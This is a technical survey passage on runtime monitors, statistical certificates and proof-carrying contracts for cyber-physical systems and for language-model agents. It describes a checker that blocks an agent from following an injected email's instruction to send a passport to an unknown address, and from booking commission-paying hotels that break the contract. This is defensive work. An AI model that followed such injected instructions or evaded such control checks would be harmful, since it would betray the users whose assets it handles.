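Environmental assumptions usually require that a condition always hold, so a monitor normally returns "unknown" during a successful run. That verdict is enough for the theorem about model monitors, which derives the safety of the present state from the past alone. For some other conditions, no finite run can produce a definite verdict.

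"Unknown" means something different here than in the brake test. Even if the car has measured its deceleration perfectly, the condition of the road a minute from now may be unknown. With noisy readings, the uncertainty is about an event that has already happened. More time may resolve either uncertainty, but a better sensor helps only with the noise. If a monitor reports only "unknown", the rest of the system can't distinguish the two cases.

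### Contracts and sequences of events

Engineers can prove before deployment that a component fulfils its assume-guarantee contract, but they can't establish that the contract's assumption holds until they know the component's surroundings. In 2016, Oleg Sokolsky and colleagues proposed that a monitor should check the assumption after deployment. The proof covers the component's behaviour, so the monitor has to watch only the inputs.

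A component usually receives its inputs through a software library, which may change their format before they reach the monitor. For example, the library might round speeds to whole metres per second. When the car brakes normally at 6 m/s², its speed falls from 20.0 to 19.4 m/s in 0.1 s. The monitor receives 20 and then 19, calculates a deceleration of 10 m/s² and raises a false alarm. On the wet road, the speed falls to 19.7 m/s, which rounds to 20, so the monitor detects no braking. Sokolsky and colleagues therefore added a second proof, completed before deployment, that an alarm from the monitor corresponds to a real violation of the assumption.

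A contract and its monitor can also become inconsistent if engineers write the environment model for the proof and the run-time check separately. In 2018, Angelo Ferrando, Louise Dennis and colleagues addressed this by using one environment model for both. They write it as a *trace expression*, a formula that defines which sequences of events can occur. It can join shorter sequences end to end, allow a choice between them or interleave them. A model checker first verifies the decision-making program against every sequence that the expression permits. During operation, a monitor compares the actual events with the same expression. An event that doesn't fit shows that the environment has behaved in a way that the verification didn't cover.

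This solves part of the problem Dennis and Fisher raised about assumptions hidden in environment models, because the monitor now receives them too. However, the monitor can detect only differences that the chosen events record. If the expression requires a "slower" event after every "brake" event, the monitor reports no violation for the car on the wet road, because the car does slow down. The engineers would need separate events for strong and weak deceleration, so they would have to know in advance that the difference mattered.

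### Who checks the monitor?

A monitor is part of the trusted base, so an error in it can defeat the purpose of the proof. VeriPhy addresses this with a compiler that is correct for every program. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, describe a method that takes less effort and checks each compiled monitor separately. They applied it to Copilot, a language NASA uses to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers.

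A Copilot monitor reads streams of sensor values and calls an alarm function when a condition is true. The language allows conditions to depend only on present values and a limited number of past ones, so the monitor can work step by step in fixed memory. Copilot translates the monitor into C, and the team's tool, CopilotVerifier, then tries to prove that the C program behaves exactly like the original.

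The proof uses a *bisimulation*, a way of matching the states of two programs. The proof must show that the programs start in matching states, and that from any pair of matching states, one step takes both programs to matching states and triggers the same alarms. The programs therefore behave alike for any number of steps.

The paper's example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures. It turns the heating on when the average is below 18 °C and off when it is above 21 °C. The Copilot version describes an endless stream, while the C version stores five numbers and overwrites the oldest at each step. All five start at 19.5 °C. If the next reading is 38.2 °C, both versions must calculate an average of 23.2 °C and turn the heating off.

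CopilotVerifier represents temperatures with symbols instead of trying them one by one, and gives the resulting formulas to an automatic solver. Five formulas show that the starting values match. Another 44 cover a single step: ten concern the stored values, 30 show that the program never reads or writes outside its memory, and four show that the alarms match.

The team completed the verifier in just under a year. The tool found several errors in Copilot's translator, including access to the wrong memory and a function that returned 1 instead of 0 for an input of 0. The team also verified a monitor that warns when an unmanned aircraft comes too close to another. Drones at NASA's Langley Research Center have flown with verified monitors that warn of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal.

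In exchange for this economy, CopilotVerifier has a larger trusted base than VeriPhy. It relies on an ordinary C compiler, two libraries that describe the meaning of Copilot and compiled C programs, and the solver. It checks code compiled with almost no optimization, so users who later optimize the code have to trust the compiler to preserve its behaviour. By default, it does not interpret operations on decimal numbers and checks only that both programs apply the same ones in the same order.

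The monitor itself may need an assumption about its environment. If a monitor's condition adds 1 to a 32-bit sensor value, the result is undefined in C when the value is the largest possible. In its strict mode, CopilotVerifier rejects such a monitor unless the user states that the input never reaches that value, which the tool then assumes is true. The alarm functions, which the user writes separately, must also not modify the monitor's memory.

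Scott and colleagues distinguish this kind of verification from *validation*, which checks whether the monitor enforces the property engineers intended. If an engineer writes 3 m/s² instead of 5 m/s² in the brake check, CopilotVerifier can prove that the compiled monitor correctly implements the wrong limit. ModelPlex avoids this mistake by deriving the limit from the model used in the safety proof, but the engineer still has to choose a model that includes the brakes.

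## What can be certified when the evidence is statistical?

Noisy readings can leave a monitor unable to decide whether an assumption holds, as when an inaccurate speed sensor left the car's braking check at "unknown". The monitor may still be able to estimate the probability that the assumption holds. If it estimates a 0.9 probability that the road allows braking at 5 m/s², a certificate can include that number, but engineers have to know what it means and how it combines with the probabilities of the other assumptions.

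Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, call a monitor's estimate of the probability that an assumption holds its *confidence*, and want it to be *calibrated*. This means, for example, that the assumption holds on 90% of the occasions when the monitor outputs 0.9. Calibration alone doesn't make a monitor useful. If 90% of roads have enough grip, a monitor that always outputs 0.9 is calibrated but gives the same output for wet and dry roads.

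Their method has three steps:

1. Engineers verify the system and write a logical formula stating which combinations of assumptions are enough for safety.
2. They build a monitor for each assumption and use recorded runs to correct its output. For example, if the assumption held in only 80% of the cases where the monitor gave 0.9, the correction lowers 0.9 to about 0.8.
3. A *composition function* combines the corrected outputs into one confidence in the guarantee.

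### Why dependence between failures matters

Suppose the stopping proof needs three assumptions: the road has enough grip, perception detects the obstacle in time, and the controller reacts within 0.5 s. Each holds with probability 0.90. However the failures are related, the chance that at least one assumption fails is at most 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.30, so all three hold with probability at least 0.70. If the failures are independent, all three hold with probability 0.90³ = 0.729.

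Dependence matters much more for backups. Suppose the car has three sensors, each working with probability 0.90, and needs only one to work.

| How the failures are related | All three must hold | One is enough |
|---|---|---|
| No two ever happen together | 0.70 | 1 |
| Independent | 0.729 | 0.999 |
| Always happen together | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Three sensors that each fail in 1 of 10 cases will all fail together in 1 of 1,000 if their failures are independent. If fog blinds all three whenever it blinds one, they will all fail together in 1 of 10. Ruchkin and colleagues write that assuming independence is conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violation. That warning is right for backups, where only one sensor has to work. But if three assumptions must all hold, and each holds with probability 0.9, independence gives a probability of 0.729 that they all do. A shared cause raises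 the true probability above that, so assuming independence is conservative in this case.

Shared causes are common. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and uses sonar to detect obstacles. Murky water can cause missed obstacles, false detections and wrong distance estimates at the same time, so they recommend one probability model for all the assumptions about a component.

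How the logical formula combines the assumptions also matters, because requiring all of them at every moment would make the confidence needlessly low. Missed obstacles affect the proof only when the vehicle's detector reports no obstacle, while false alarms and distance errors affect it only when the detector reports one. The paper explains this correctly, but its printed formula swaps the assumptions about missed obstacles and false alarms. A monitor built from that formula would ignore missed obstacles when the detector reports no obstacle.

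### Results for an underwater vehicle and a mountain car

The 2021 experiments used two simulated systems with two assumptions each. The underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 m and 50 m from the pipeline for the next 30 seconds. Its assumptions were that its position and heading were among those for which verification had succeeded, and that it moved as the model predicted. In each of the 194 runs, a fin had a 33% chance of sticking, which would break the second assumption. The other system was the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a weak car has to roll back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. The car had 110 steps to reach the top, and in some of its 2,002 runs the hill was steeper than the model assumed.

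The researchers compared each method's confidence with how often the system stayed safe. The average error is the typical gap between the two. To find the largest overestimate, they sorted the outputs into ten bands and took the largest gap by which confidence exceeded the true rate in any band.

| Method | Underwater vehicle, average error | Underwater vehicle, largest overestimate | Mountain car, average error | Mountain car, largest overestimate |
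|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.111 | 0.316 | 0.285 | 0.456 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.239 | 0.317 | 0.241 | 0.436 |
| Product of the two | 0.107 | 0.184 | 0.129 | 0.180 |
| Weighted average | 0.188 | 0.417 | 0.223 | 0.467 |
| Logistic regression | 0.079 | 0.143 | 0.129 | −0.018 |

Multiplying the two outputs worked better than using either monitor alone. Logistic regression did at least as well, but it must be fitted to data recorded with both monitors running together. The negative number means it underestimated safety in every band.

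Failure of the assumptions was also a good indicator of danger. When they failed, the underwater vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time and the mountain car 18%. Given a randomly chosen safe moment and a randomly chosen unsafe one, the product gives the safe moment a higher confidence about 82% of the time for the vehicle and 78% for the car.

Even so, a reported confidence of 0.95 may overstate safety by 0.18. Engineers can tune the correction to penalize overconfidence. For the underwater vehicle, this removed the product's overestimates but raised its average error to 0.31. For the mountain car, the largest overestimate barely changed, at 0.176. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such confidence as an early warning and leaving the final decision about safety to another method.

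The proven bounds are also loose. Suppose both monitors are perfectly calibrated and the product of their outputs is x. Each output is then at least x, because neither can exceed 1. If the assumptions are independent given the product, both hold with probability at least x². A combined confidence of 0.9 therefore guarantees a probability of only 0.81, and one of 0.5 only 0.25. The bounds cover two assumptions, and the case of three or more remains open.

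### Conformal prediction as a certificate

*Conformal prediction* provides a proven error rate even when the monitor's probabilities are inaccurate. For example, it can turn a neural network's estimate of the distance to an obstacle into a distance the car can rely on 95% of the time.

1. Engineers collect 99 recorded cases that they did not use for training and measure the true distance in each.
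2. They give each case a score, here the number of metres by which the network overestimated the distance.
3. They sort the scores and take the 95th smallest as a threshold.
4. The car subtracts the threshold from each new estimate.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) state the general rule in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. With n scores and an error target α, the threshold is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest score, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Here n = 99 and α = 0.05, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 4 m and the network estimates 54 m, the certified claim is that the obstacle is at least 50 m away. A small checker can repeat the sorting and the subtraction.

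*Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a short proof that uses only ranks. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. With probability 0.95, it is among the 95 smallest scores and therefore no larger than the threshold. This holds however inaccurate the network is, but an inaccurate network produces a large threshold, which makes the car brake earlier.

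The 95% is an average over cases, so it doesn't apply separately to the obstacle now in front of the car. Suppose 90% of cases are in clear weather, where the threshold is large enough 98% of the time, and 10% are in fog, where it is large enough only 68% of the time. The average is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.95, so the certificate is valid, but nearly a third of its claims in fog are false. The 95% is also an average over possible sets of calibration data, so an unlucky set of 99 cases might give a threshold that is large enough for only 91% of future cases.

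An error rate of 5% is far too high for emergency braking. With 99 scores, the lowest target error rate that gives a finite threshold is 1%, and that threshold is the largest score. A target of one error in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 scores, so even with this method it is hard to show by testing that a failure is very rare.

### When the road differs from the calibration data

The rank argument requires the 100 cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent cases from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but summer recordings followed by a winter drive are not, nor are a hundred video frames if their order carries information. Exchangeability is therefore an environmental assumption, and the checker can't confirm it from the arithmetic.

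When data are not exchangeable, conformal prediction can miss its coverage target. Barber and colleagues applied ordinary conformal prediction to records of electricity use in Australia with a target of 90%. For a long stretch of the data, the share of intervals that contained the true value fell far below the target.

The size of the loss depends on how far the new distribution is from the old one. The *total-variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) shows that coverage, the share of correct claims, falls by at most this distance. A shift of 0.03 can thus lower coverage from 0.95 to 0.92 at worst, when the claim is false in every additional case. If the share of foggy cases rises from 10% to 13%, the shift is also 0.03, but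 coverage falls only to 0.94.

If engineers know that the shift is at most 0.03, they can aim for 98% instead of 95% by using the 98th smallest score. At least 95% of the claims then remain correct, but the car needs a larger safety margin.

Barber and colleagues handle gradual drift by giving less weight to old data. Suppose 49 of the 99 calibration cases are old and differ from today's conditions by a distance of 0.10, while the other 50 are recent and differ by 0.01. If the cases are independent and weighted equally, the bound allows coverage to fall by about 10 percentage points. If the engineers weight the old cases at zero, the bound allows a loss of about 2 points. They have to choose the weights without looking at the data, so they need some reason to believe that recent cases resemble today's.

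Engineers need a way to obtain the bound on the shift. Correia and Louizos consider it impractical to estimate the total-variation distance without knowing the formulas for both distributions. They use distances that engineers can calculate from samples of scores, but those scores require true answers from the new environment, and engineers who had enough of these answers could recalibrate instead of bounding the shift.

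For networks that choose from a fixed list of labels, Correia and Louizos derive a bound that needs only unlabelled data. The true label is unknown, but it must be on the list, so its score lies between the lowest and highest scores on the list. They admit that these bounds can be loose. Their main bounds also concern the average loss over all possible error targets, and the loss at a 5% target may be larger.

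The bounds can be tighter if they use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance instead of total variation. Conformal prediction only compares scores with a threshold, so it is affected only by changes in the share of scores below a threshold, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest such change. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives an example where the total-variation bound can't support any useful guarantee, but bounds based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance support a prediction interval with 90% coverage. Engineers still have to assume a limit on this distance for roads the car hasn't driven on yet.

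### Detecting unfamiliar data

An *out-of-distribution detector* monitors the assumption that no shift has occurred. It scores how unusual each input is compared with the training or calibration data, and raises an alarm when the score is too high.

Engineers can use the conformal rule to set the alarm threshold. If they score 99 familiar images and use the 95th smallest score as the threshold, the detector raises an alarm on at most 5% of new familiar images. At ten images a second, that is about one false alarm every two seconds. The rule doesn't limit missed alarms, because unfamiliar images could come from any distribution, including one that produces ordinary scores. Engineers can measure how often a detector misses fog or snow, but the result doesn't carry over to kinds of images they never tested.

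A detector that examines images one at a time can also miss a change in how often each kind of image occurs. Suppose fog rises from 10% of cases to 40%. Each foggy image is familiar, because the calibration data contained fog, but the coverage in the earlier example falls from 95% to 86%. To find this kind of shift, a monitor has to look at many cases together. Barber and colleagues point to sequential tests that do this with conformal scores. If the cases are exchangeable, the ranks of new scores among the old ones should be spread evenly, so a long run of high ranks is evidence of a shift. The car has to drive through some of the fog before there is enough evidence to detect the shift.

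An alarm is also hard to relate to the guarantee. Ruchkin and colleagues note that no one knows how much an unfamiliar image of a stop sign weakens a proof of collision avoidance. An unusual billboard may trigger the alarm without affecting the distance estimate, while a thin layer of ice may double the stopping distance even though the image looks normal.

The second monitor in the experiments, a related kind of alarm, checked the assumed model of how the system moves against the last few observations. It gave higher confidence to a random moment when the model held than to a random moment when it didn't about 76% of the time for the mountain car and 68% for the underwater vehicle, compared with 50% by chance. For predicting safety itself, the corresponding figures were 67% and 66%.

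### Validating a vision system in a new environment

Engineers can test the assumption about perception directly if they can collect labelled data from a new environment before using the system there. The taxiing aircraft study used TaxiNet's measured error rates in its model, but the network might make different errors at another airport. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this problem.

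1. For each small region of the system's states, they count how often perception makes errors of each size, and calculate an interval that should contain the true rate.
2. A model checker finds the lowest probability of meeting the safety requirement that any rates within these intervals allow.
3. They collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that the new error rates also lie within the intervals.

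The third step uses Bayesian statistics, which represents uncertainty about a rate as a probability distribution and updates it with data. Suppose the interval for the rate of correct estimates in some region is 0.85 to 0.95, and the engineers consider every rate equally likely before seeing new data. The calculation gives these results.

| Correct estimates in the new environment | Probability that the true rate is between 0.85 and 0.95 |
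|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 19% |
| 18 of 20 | 54% |
| 180 of 200 | 97% |

The last two rows have the same success rate, but 20 images are too few to establish that rate. If the model checker's result is 0.95, the final statement is "with 97% confidence, at least 95% of runs are safe". The 97% describes the engineers' knowledge of the new environment, and the 95% describes the system's behaviour.

A real model has many regions, and the guarantee needs a single confidence for all of them. Peper and colleagues describe the lowest regional value as conservative but find it too sensitive to regions with little data, so in practice they use the median. The median does not show how low the values are in the worse half of the regions, and their theorem does not cover its use.

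Even the lowest value is too high, for the reason given in the table on dependence. The proof needs all the regions to fit at once. If 100 regions each fit with probability 0.99, a calculation that treats them as independent gives a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, that they all fit.

The team tested the method on a simulated vehicle that follows waypoints and on a mountain car that estimates its position from camera images. They report that the method reliably distinguished the original environment from altered ones. This makes it useful for detecting a change in the environment before deployment, even if the median doesn't support the stated guarantee.

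### Learning a cautious model for a monitor

A monitor often has to predict dangers that depend on things it can't observe directly, such as whether a vehicle beside a runway is about to cross. A *hidden Markov model* suits this task. It consists of a set of hidden states, the probabilities of moving between them, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. From a sequence of readings, the monitor can calculate the risk of a violation within a given number of steps.

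Engineers usually have to estimate the probabilities from data, and the estimates are unreliable for rare situations. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) replace each probability with an interval that narrows as data arrive. The monitor reports the highest risk consistent with these intervals.

Suppose the engineers start with an interval of 0.01 to 0.99 for the probability that the vehicle starts to cross, and give it the weight of 10 observations. If the vehicle crosses in 3 of 100 observed cases, the upper limit becomes (10 × 0.99 + 3)/110, or about 0.12. In a rarer situation with only two observations and no crossing, the upper limit is (10 × 0.99 + 0)/12, or about 0.83. Plain counting would give 0.03 and 0, so an ordinary model would treat the rarer situation as perfectly safe.

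The learning program also looks for sequences where the lowest and highest possible risks are far apart, and collects more simulated data near them. In one benchmark, this produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two thirds as many states, but in another it made little difference.

Skurka and colleagues compared their monitors with an ideal one that knows the true probabilities. In a test where one robot tries to avoid another, the ordinary hidden Markov model underestimated the risk for almost half of the sequences, while the interval version almost always overestimated it. A monitor based on conformal prediction was much less accurate, which they attribute to its being designed for systems whose movements aren't random. In a larger version of this test, the interval monitor took 20 ms per estimate, the ordinary model 1.8 ms, and the conformal monitor 1.6 ms.

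The proof that the monitor never underestimates the ideal risk assumes that the true probabilities lie inside the intervals. The learning method guarantees that the intervals converge to the true values as the number of samples grows without limit, provided the engineers have chosen the right hidden states. When the team left out some of the variables in a snakes-and-ladders game, the monitor underestimated some risks. On the two largest airport models, every method gave results far from the ideal, perhaps because violations were so rare in the data. All the data came from simulations, so the intervals describe the simulator's traffic.

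### Combining tests with proofs

Engineers may be able to prove a guarantee for some conditions and need tests only for the rest. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines evidence from simulated tests, machine-checked proofs in Lean, and assumptions such as a manufacturer's specification for a sensor. The engineer divides the system into components and gives each an assume-guarantee contract. The tool calculates a lower bound on the probability that the whole system meets its requirement, and records which evidence supports each step.

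If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, ScenicProver uses p₁ + p₂ − 1 as the lower bound for their combination. This is the same reasoning that gave 0.70 for three assumptions, and it doesn't require the contracts' failures to be independent. Each bound also has a confidence level, such as 99.9%. The tool multiplies these levels, which assumes that the tests behind the bounds are independent.

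The main example is an emergency braking system that must keep its distance from the car ahead. It has a radar, a laser sensor and a camera, and uses the median of their three distance estimates. The radar's specification applies if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's applies if there is no rain or snow. When both apply, two of the three estimates are accurate. The median lies between any two of the three, so it is accurate even if the camera's estimate is wrong. The researchers proved this in Lean.

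Both specifications applied in 35% of the situations. The tool could count these as successes and use all its simulation time on the other 65%. In the second example, a drone flying along a wall in wind, the proof covered 53% of situations.

| System | Confidence | Tests of the whole system, 8 hours | Proofs and tests, 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 99.8% | at least 91.55% | at least 94.59% |
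| Drone | 99.9% | at least 99.61% | at least 99.81% |

For the braking system, the combined method gave a better bound after 15 minutes than ordinary testing did after 8 hours. The bounds are low partly because they allow for the limited number of tests, so they don't mean the braking system failed in 5.41% of the tests. One percentage point of that figure comes from the researchers' assumption that full braking slows the car as specified at least 99% of the time.

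These results apply to the simulated system. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to later work, and they modelled the braking system's sensors by adding artificial errors to the true distance. The engineer also chooses how often it rains in the simulation. In a wetter region, the laser's specification would apply less often, and the 94.59% bound might not hold even if every component met its contract.

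The proofs themselves need less trust, because Lean checks each one against a statement that ScenicProver generates from the contracts. As with proof-carrying code, nobody has to trust the proof's author. The researchers spent significant time writing the braking system's proofs by hand, but for the drone they used Claude Code, an AI coding agent, which wrote the proofs in a few minutes.

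## How do software agents built on language models carry evidence for their actions?

The AI coding agent in the ScenicProver study wrote the drone's proofs before any flight. An agent could also write a proof for each of its own actions. In such an agent, a language model chooses an action, reads the result, and then chooses the next action. It acts through *tools*, which are operations such as sending an email or booking a room. Each request to run a tool is a *tool call*.

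The environment of a software agent built on a language model consists of accounts, files and other companies' services. Some assumptions about these are easier to support than assumptions about a road. For example, a payment program can keep an exact list of the payments it has sent. Other assumptions are just as uncertain as those about a road, because a hotel can cancel a booking, a bank can add a fee, and another program can edit a file just after the agent has read it.

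### A proof for every tool call

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the division of labour in proof-carrying code to tool calls. In its main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, which may make mistakes or prefer hotels that pay the agency a commission. The two sides therefore sign a contract in a formal language. A program called the *Airlock* serves as the checker and enforces the contract. It also holds the passport and the 300 euros that the agency will earn.

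The contract has these parts:

- The *state* is a record of everything relevant to the agreement, such as the money committed, the bookings, the hotel ratings and who has received the passport.
- The *constraint*, written C, must hold at every instant. Here it requires that commitments, including fees, never exceed 2,000 euros, that only the designated consulate receives the passport, and that every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
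- The *view* is the part of the state that the agent can see. This agent sees the task records but not the contents of the passport.
- Each tool has a *tool model*, written D(i, s, s′). It is true if an operation with input i that starts in state s might pass through state s′.
- A control routine, which only the Airlock can run, keeps the constraint true between calls. It also closes the contract and refunds the 300 euros if the visa office refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

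A tool model must cover every state the operation can reach, including intermediate states and states that result from changes other people make while it runs. It may also allow states that never occur, which makes the agent's task harder but does not weaken the guarantee.

A call then goes through four steps.

1. The Airlock reads the state and shows the agent its view, v.
2. The agent chooses a tool and an input i, and submits them with a proof written in Lean. A separate proof-finding program may write the proof.
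3. The Airlock works out for itself which statement the proof has to establish, so the agent can't substitute an easier one.
4. Lean's core checker examines the proof. If it accepts the proof, the Airlock runs the call. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent receives an error message.

The statement in step 3 is that the following holds for every active state s that satisfies C and produces the view v:

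(some s′ satisfies D(i, s, s′)) ∧ (every s′ that satisfies D(i, s, s′) also satisfies C)

The right-hand part means that nothing the call might do breaks the constraint. The left-hand part excludes calls that the tool model doesn't cover. Without it, such a call would pass, because "every outcome is compliant" is true when the model lists no outcomes.

Contract designers can also use the left-hand part to set preconditions. For example, the model of the tool that pays the agency has outcomes only if the agent has booked all three nights and the visa office has granted the visa. The agent therefore has to prove both before the Airlock releases the money. Once it has, the family cannot withhold payment.

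In the paper's sample session, the agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission. The hotel has no rating, so the required statement is false and the checker rejects the proof. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, which is recorded, so asking again returns the same 5. It then finds a hotel with a rating of 8 and books it for 900 euros. When the agent later tries to follow an email's instructions to send the passport to an unknown address, the Airlock rejects that call too. The Airlock can reject both calls without recognizing the conflict of interest or the deceptive email, because neither call satisfies the contract.

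### Why the Airlock may reject a booking that would fit the budget

In an example that is not from the paper, the agent has committed 900 euros of its 2,000-euro budget and wants to book a room for 1,000 euros. The booking service may add a fee of up to 150 euros, so the tool model allows any total from 900 euros, before the booking takes effect, to 900 + 1,000 + 150 = 2,050 euros. The Airlock accepts the call only if the agent proves that every total in this range is at most 2,000 euros. No valid proof exists because the total could reach 2,050 euros, so the Airlock rejects the call.

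The actual fee might be only 40 euros, which would bring the total to 1,940. The rejection means only that the available information doesn't guarantee the booking will stay within budget.

The agent could look for a room for 950 euros or less. It could also ask the service for a binding quote. If the service commits to a fee of at most 100 euros and the state records this, the highest possible total is 2,000 and the proof succeeds. The travel contract in the paper uses a third solution, in which the amount in a booking request is a cap on all charges. The agent could request the room with a cap of 1,100 euros, and the service would have to reject the booking if the price and fee exceeded that. The quote and the cap both depend on a company honoring its commitment.

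Hidden information has the same effect as an uncertain fee. Suppose the family has made a private booking from the same budget, and the agent can see only that it cost at most 100 euros. The amount already committed could then be anywhere from 900 to 1,000 euros. If the agent wants a room for 900 euros with the same possible fee, the highest total is 1,950 euros if the private booking cost nothing and 2,050 if it cost 100. The proof has to cover both cases, and the second is over budget, so it fails. If the view showed that the private booking had cost 20 euros, the highest total would be 1,970 and the agent could book the room.

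The state can also change while the agent looks for a proof. Each request therefore states the view it is based on and the number of control steps that may pass before the call runs. The proof must hold for every state that those steps could produce, so allowing more steps gives the agent more time but requires it to prove more. Suppose the booking service closes at 18:00, a control step takes at most one minute, and the agent's view dates from 17:50. If the agent allows for eight steps, the call starts by 17:58 and the proof can succeed. If it allows for twelve, the call might start at 18:02, after the service closes, so no proof exists.

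A fixed rule would be simpler than a proof for every call, but it can reject bookings that stay within budget. A limit of 600 euros a night keeps three nights within 2,000 euros, but it also rejects one night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, which total 1,900. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that no safe rule based on the same view, tool models and allowance can admit a call for which their statement is false. Their condition is therefore the most permissive safe one, much like the weakest assumption that designers compute for a component. The agent can make the additional calls this condition permits only if it can find the proofs.

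### Fidelity and adequacy

These proofs concern the state, which is a record, but the family cares about its bank account and passport. Li and colleagues' formula connects a model to the world through a single assumption, A. Ciliberto and colleagues divide this connection into smaller conditions, two of which link the record to the family's interests.

Let w be the world, and let ρ(w, s) mean that the state s truly describes w. The description can be partial or cautious. For example, "at most 1,000 euros spent" is true if the family has spent 700.

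*Fidelity* means that the state is a true description when the contract starts, and that every operation keeps it true. *Adequacy* means that a true record that satisfies the constraint is enough for the protection the family wants:

ρ(w, s) ∧ C(s) ⇒ Safe(w)

In the budget example, suppose the agent books a room for 950 euros and the state reserves another 150 for the fee, so the record shows 2,000. If the service charges a fee of 200, the family has committed 2,050. The proof was correct, but the record is now false, so fidelity has failed. Suppose instead that the service charges 150 as expected, but the family also meant the budget to cover the visa fee, which the contract omits. The record is true and satisfies the constraint, but the family still overspends because the contract is inadequate.

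Designers can establish part of fidelity by writing the payment program carefully. In one of the paper's modules, the program records each payment instruction in a protected register before sending it to the provider. If the program sent the instruction first and crashed before recording it, the register could omit a real payment, because the provider may charge the account at once. The program also keeps the entry if the provider never replies, since a charge may still follow. The register then contains every instruction that the provider could act on, as long as no other program can send one.

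Other parts of fidelity depend on the service. A correct reading of an empty mailbox doesn't establish that no messages are waiting, because the mail service might have deleted some before the agent processed them. The parties can draw that conclusion only if they also assume that the service keeps every message until the agent acknowledges it. Missing LiDAR readings raise the same problem.

Adequacy can be proved only in part. Once the parties have written down ρ, C and Safe, they can prove the implication, which for a simple budget takes ordinary arithmetic. But no proof can establish that Safe expresses what they want. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so the agent could satisfy every clause and still produce a useless trip. They suggest that another AI system could draft the clauses, explain them in plain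 language and search for such cases before anyone signs.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) uses Hoare logic, which relates what is true before an action to what is true after it, to certify agent actions. The proofs need no axioms beyond the logic itself, but people still have to write the conditions, such as that the user owns a file, that it lies within a permitted folder and that it is more than 30 days old. Under a deletion rule with these conditions, an agent could delete the user's only copy of a lease after 31 days. Checking Lean's list of axioms exposed a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but it would not reveal that a condition like "a backup exists" is missing.

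### How a true record goes out of date

Whether a record stays true depends on what it claims. Suppose the hotel confirms a booking at noon and cancels it at 12:05.

| Claim in the record | At 12:06 | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| "The hotel confirmed the booking at noon" | Still true | The record is genuine and nobody alters it |
| "The hotel will hold the room until 18:00" | False | The hotel keeps its commitment |
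| "The booking is confirmed" | False | Nobody has cancelled since the last reading |

The claim about noon and a signed LiDAR reading both describe past events, so later events can't make them false. But a genuine message from the hotel doesn't guarantee that the hotel will honour the booking.

The claim that the booking is confirmed is about the present, so to keep it faithful, the tool models must allow for a cancellation at any moment. If the agency is paid only when the bookings are confirmed, the agent must prove that they will still be confirmed after every control step in its allowance. No such proof exists, because the model permits a cancellation during any step. The agent could succeed only with an allowance of zero, which means the Airlock would have to receive and check the proof before another control step ran.

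The contract can avoid this by paying for confirmations that the hotel *has issued*. The agent can prove that a confirmation was issued, but the agency then gets its 300 euros even if the hotel cancelled at 12:05, so this goal is inadequate if the family wanted a room on arrival. The contract could instead rely on the hotel's commitment to hold the room until a stated time. This is closer to what the family wants, but it is harder to support because it assumes the hotel will keep its commitment.

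Ratings work the same way. The family and the agency agree in advance which language model and prompt will rate the hotels. The record "this model rated the hotel 8" is true whatever the hotel is like, so the family has to decide before signing whether such a rating is good enough evidence of quality.

### What the proofs cover

According to the paper's main theorem, the family's protection holds at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent requests. Besides fidelity and adequacy, this depends on four technical conditions: Lean's checker must accept only valid proofs, the tool models must cover everything the tools and outside events can do to the state, the control routine must start the contract in a compliant state and keep it compliant, and the Airlock must run as specified. The theorem also assumes isolation, meaning the agent can affect the protected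 system only through calls that the Airlock runs.

Ciliberto and colleagues have published a Lean version of their framework with formal definitions and machine-checked proofs. The proofs show what follows from the assumptions, but not whether a particular bank respects its payment limits. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties record who is responsible for each remaining assumption and what evidence supports it. The parties can prove an assumption, hold a company responsible for it, reduce the risk by testing or monitoring, or agree to accept the risk.

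The paper doesn't measure how well the system performs, and its sample session is an illustration with schematic proofs. It proposes that a future evaluation measure whether contracts capture the intended task, whether agents find proofs before their requests expire, and how much useful work they complete with the resources they use. According to the paper, such a study must report completed tasks alongside violations and rejections, since a system that rejected everything would never break a contract.

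Slow proofs could be a serious obstacle. An agent that needed a few minutes for each proof, as Claude Code did for the drone, would have to prove that a booking stays safe through several minutes of outside changes. Many bookings need only simple arithmetic proofs, which Lean can often find automatically, but nobody has shown how often this is enough in practice.

### Is one safe outcome enough?

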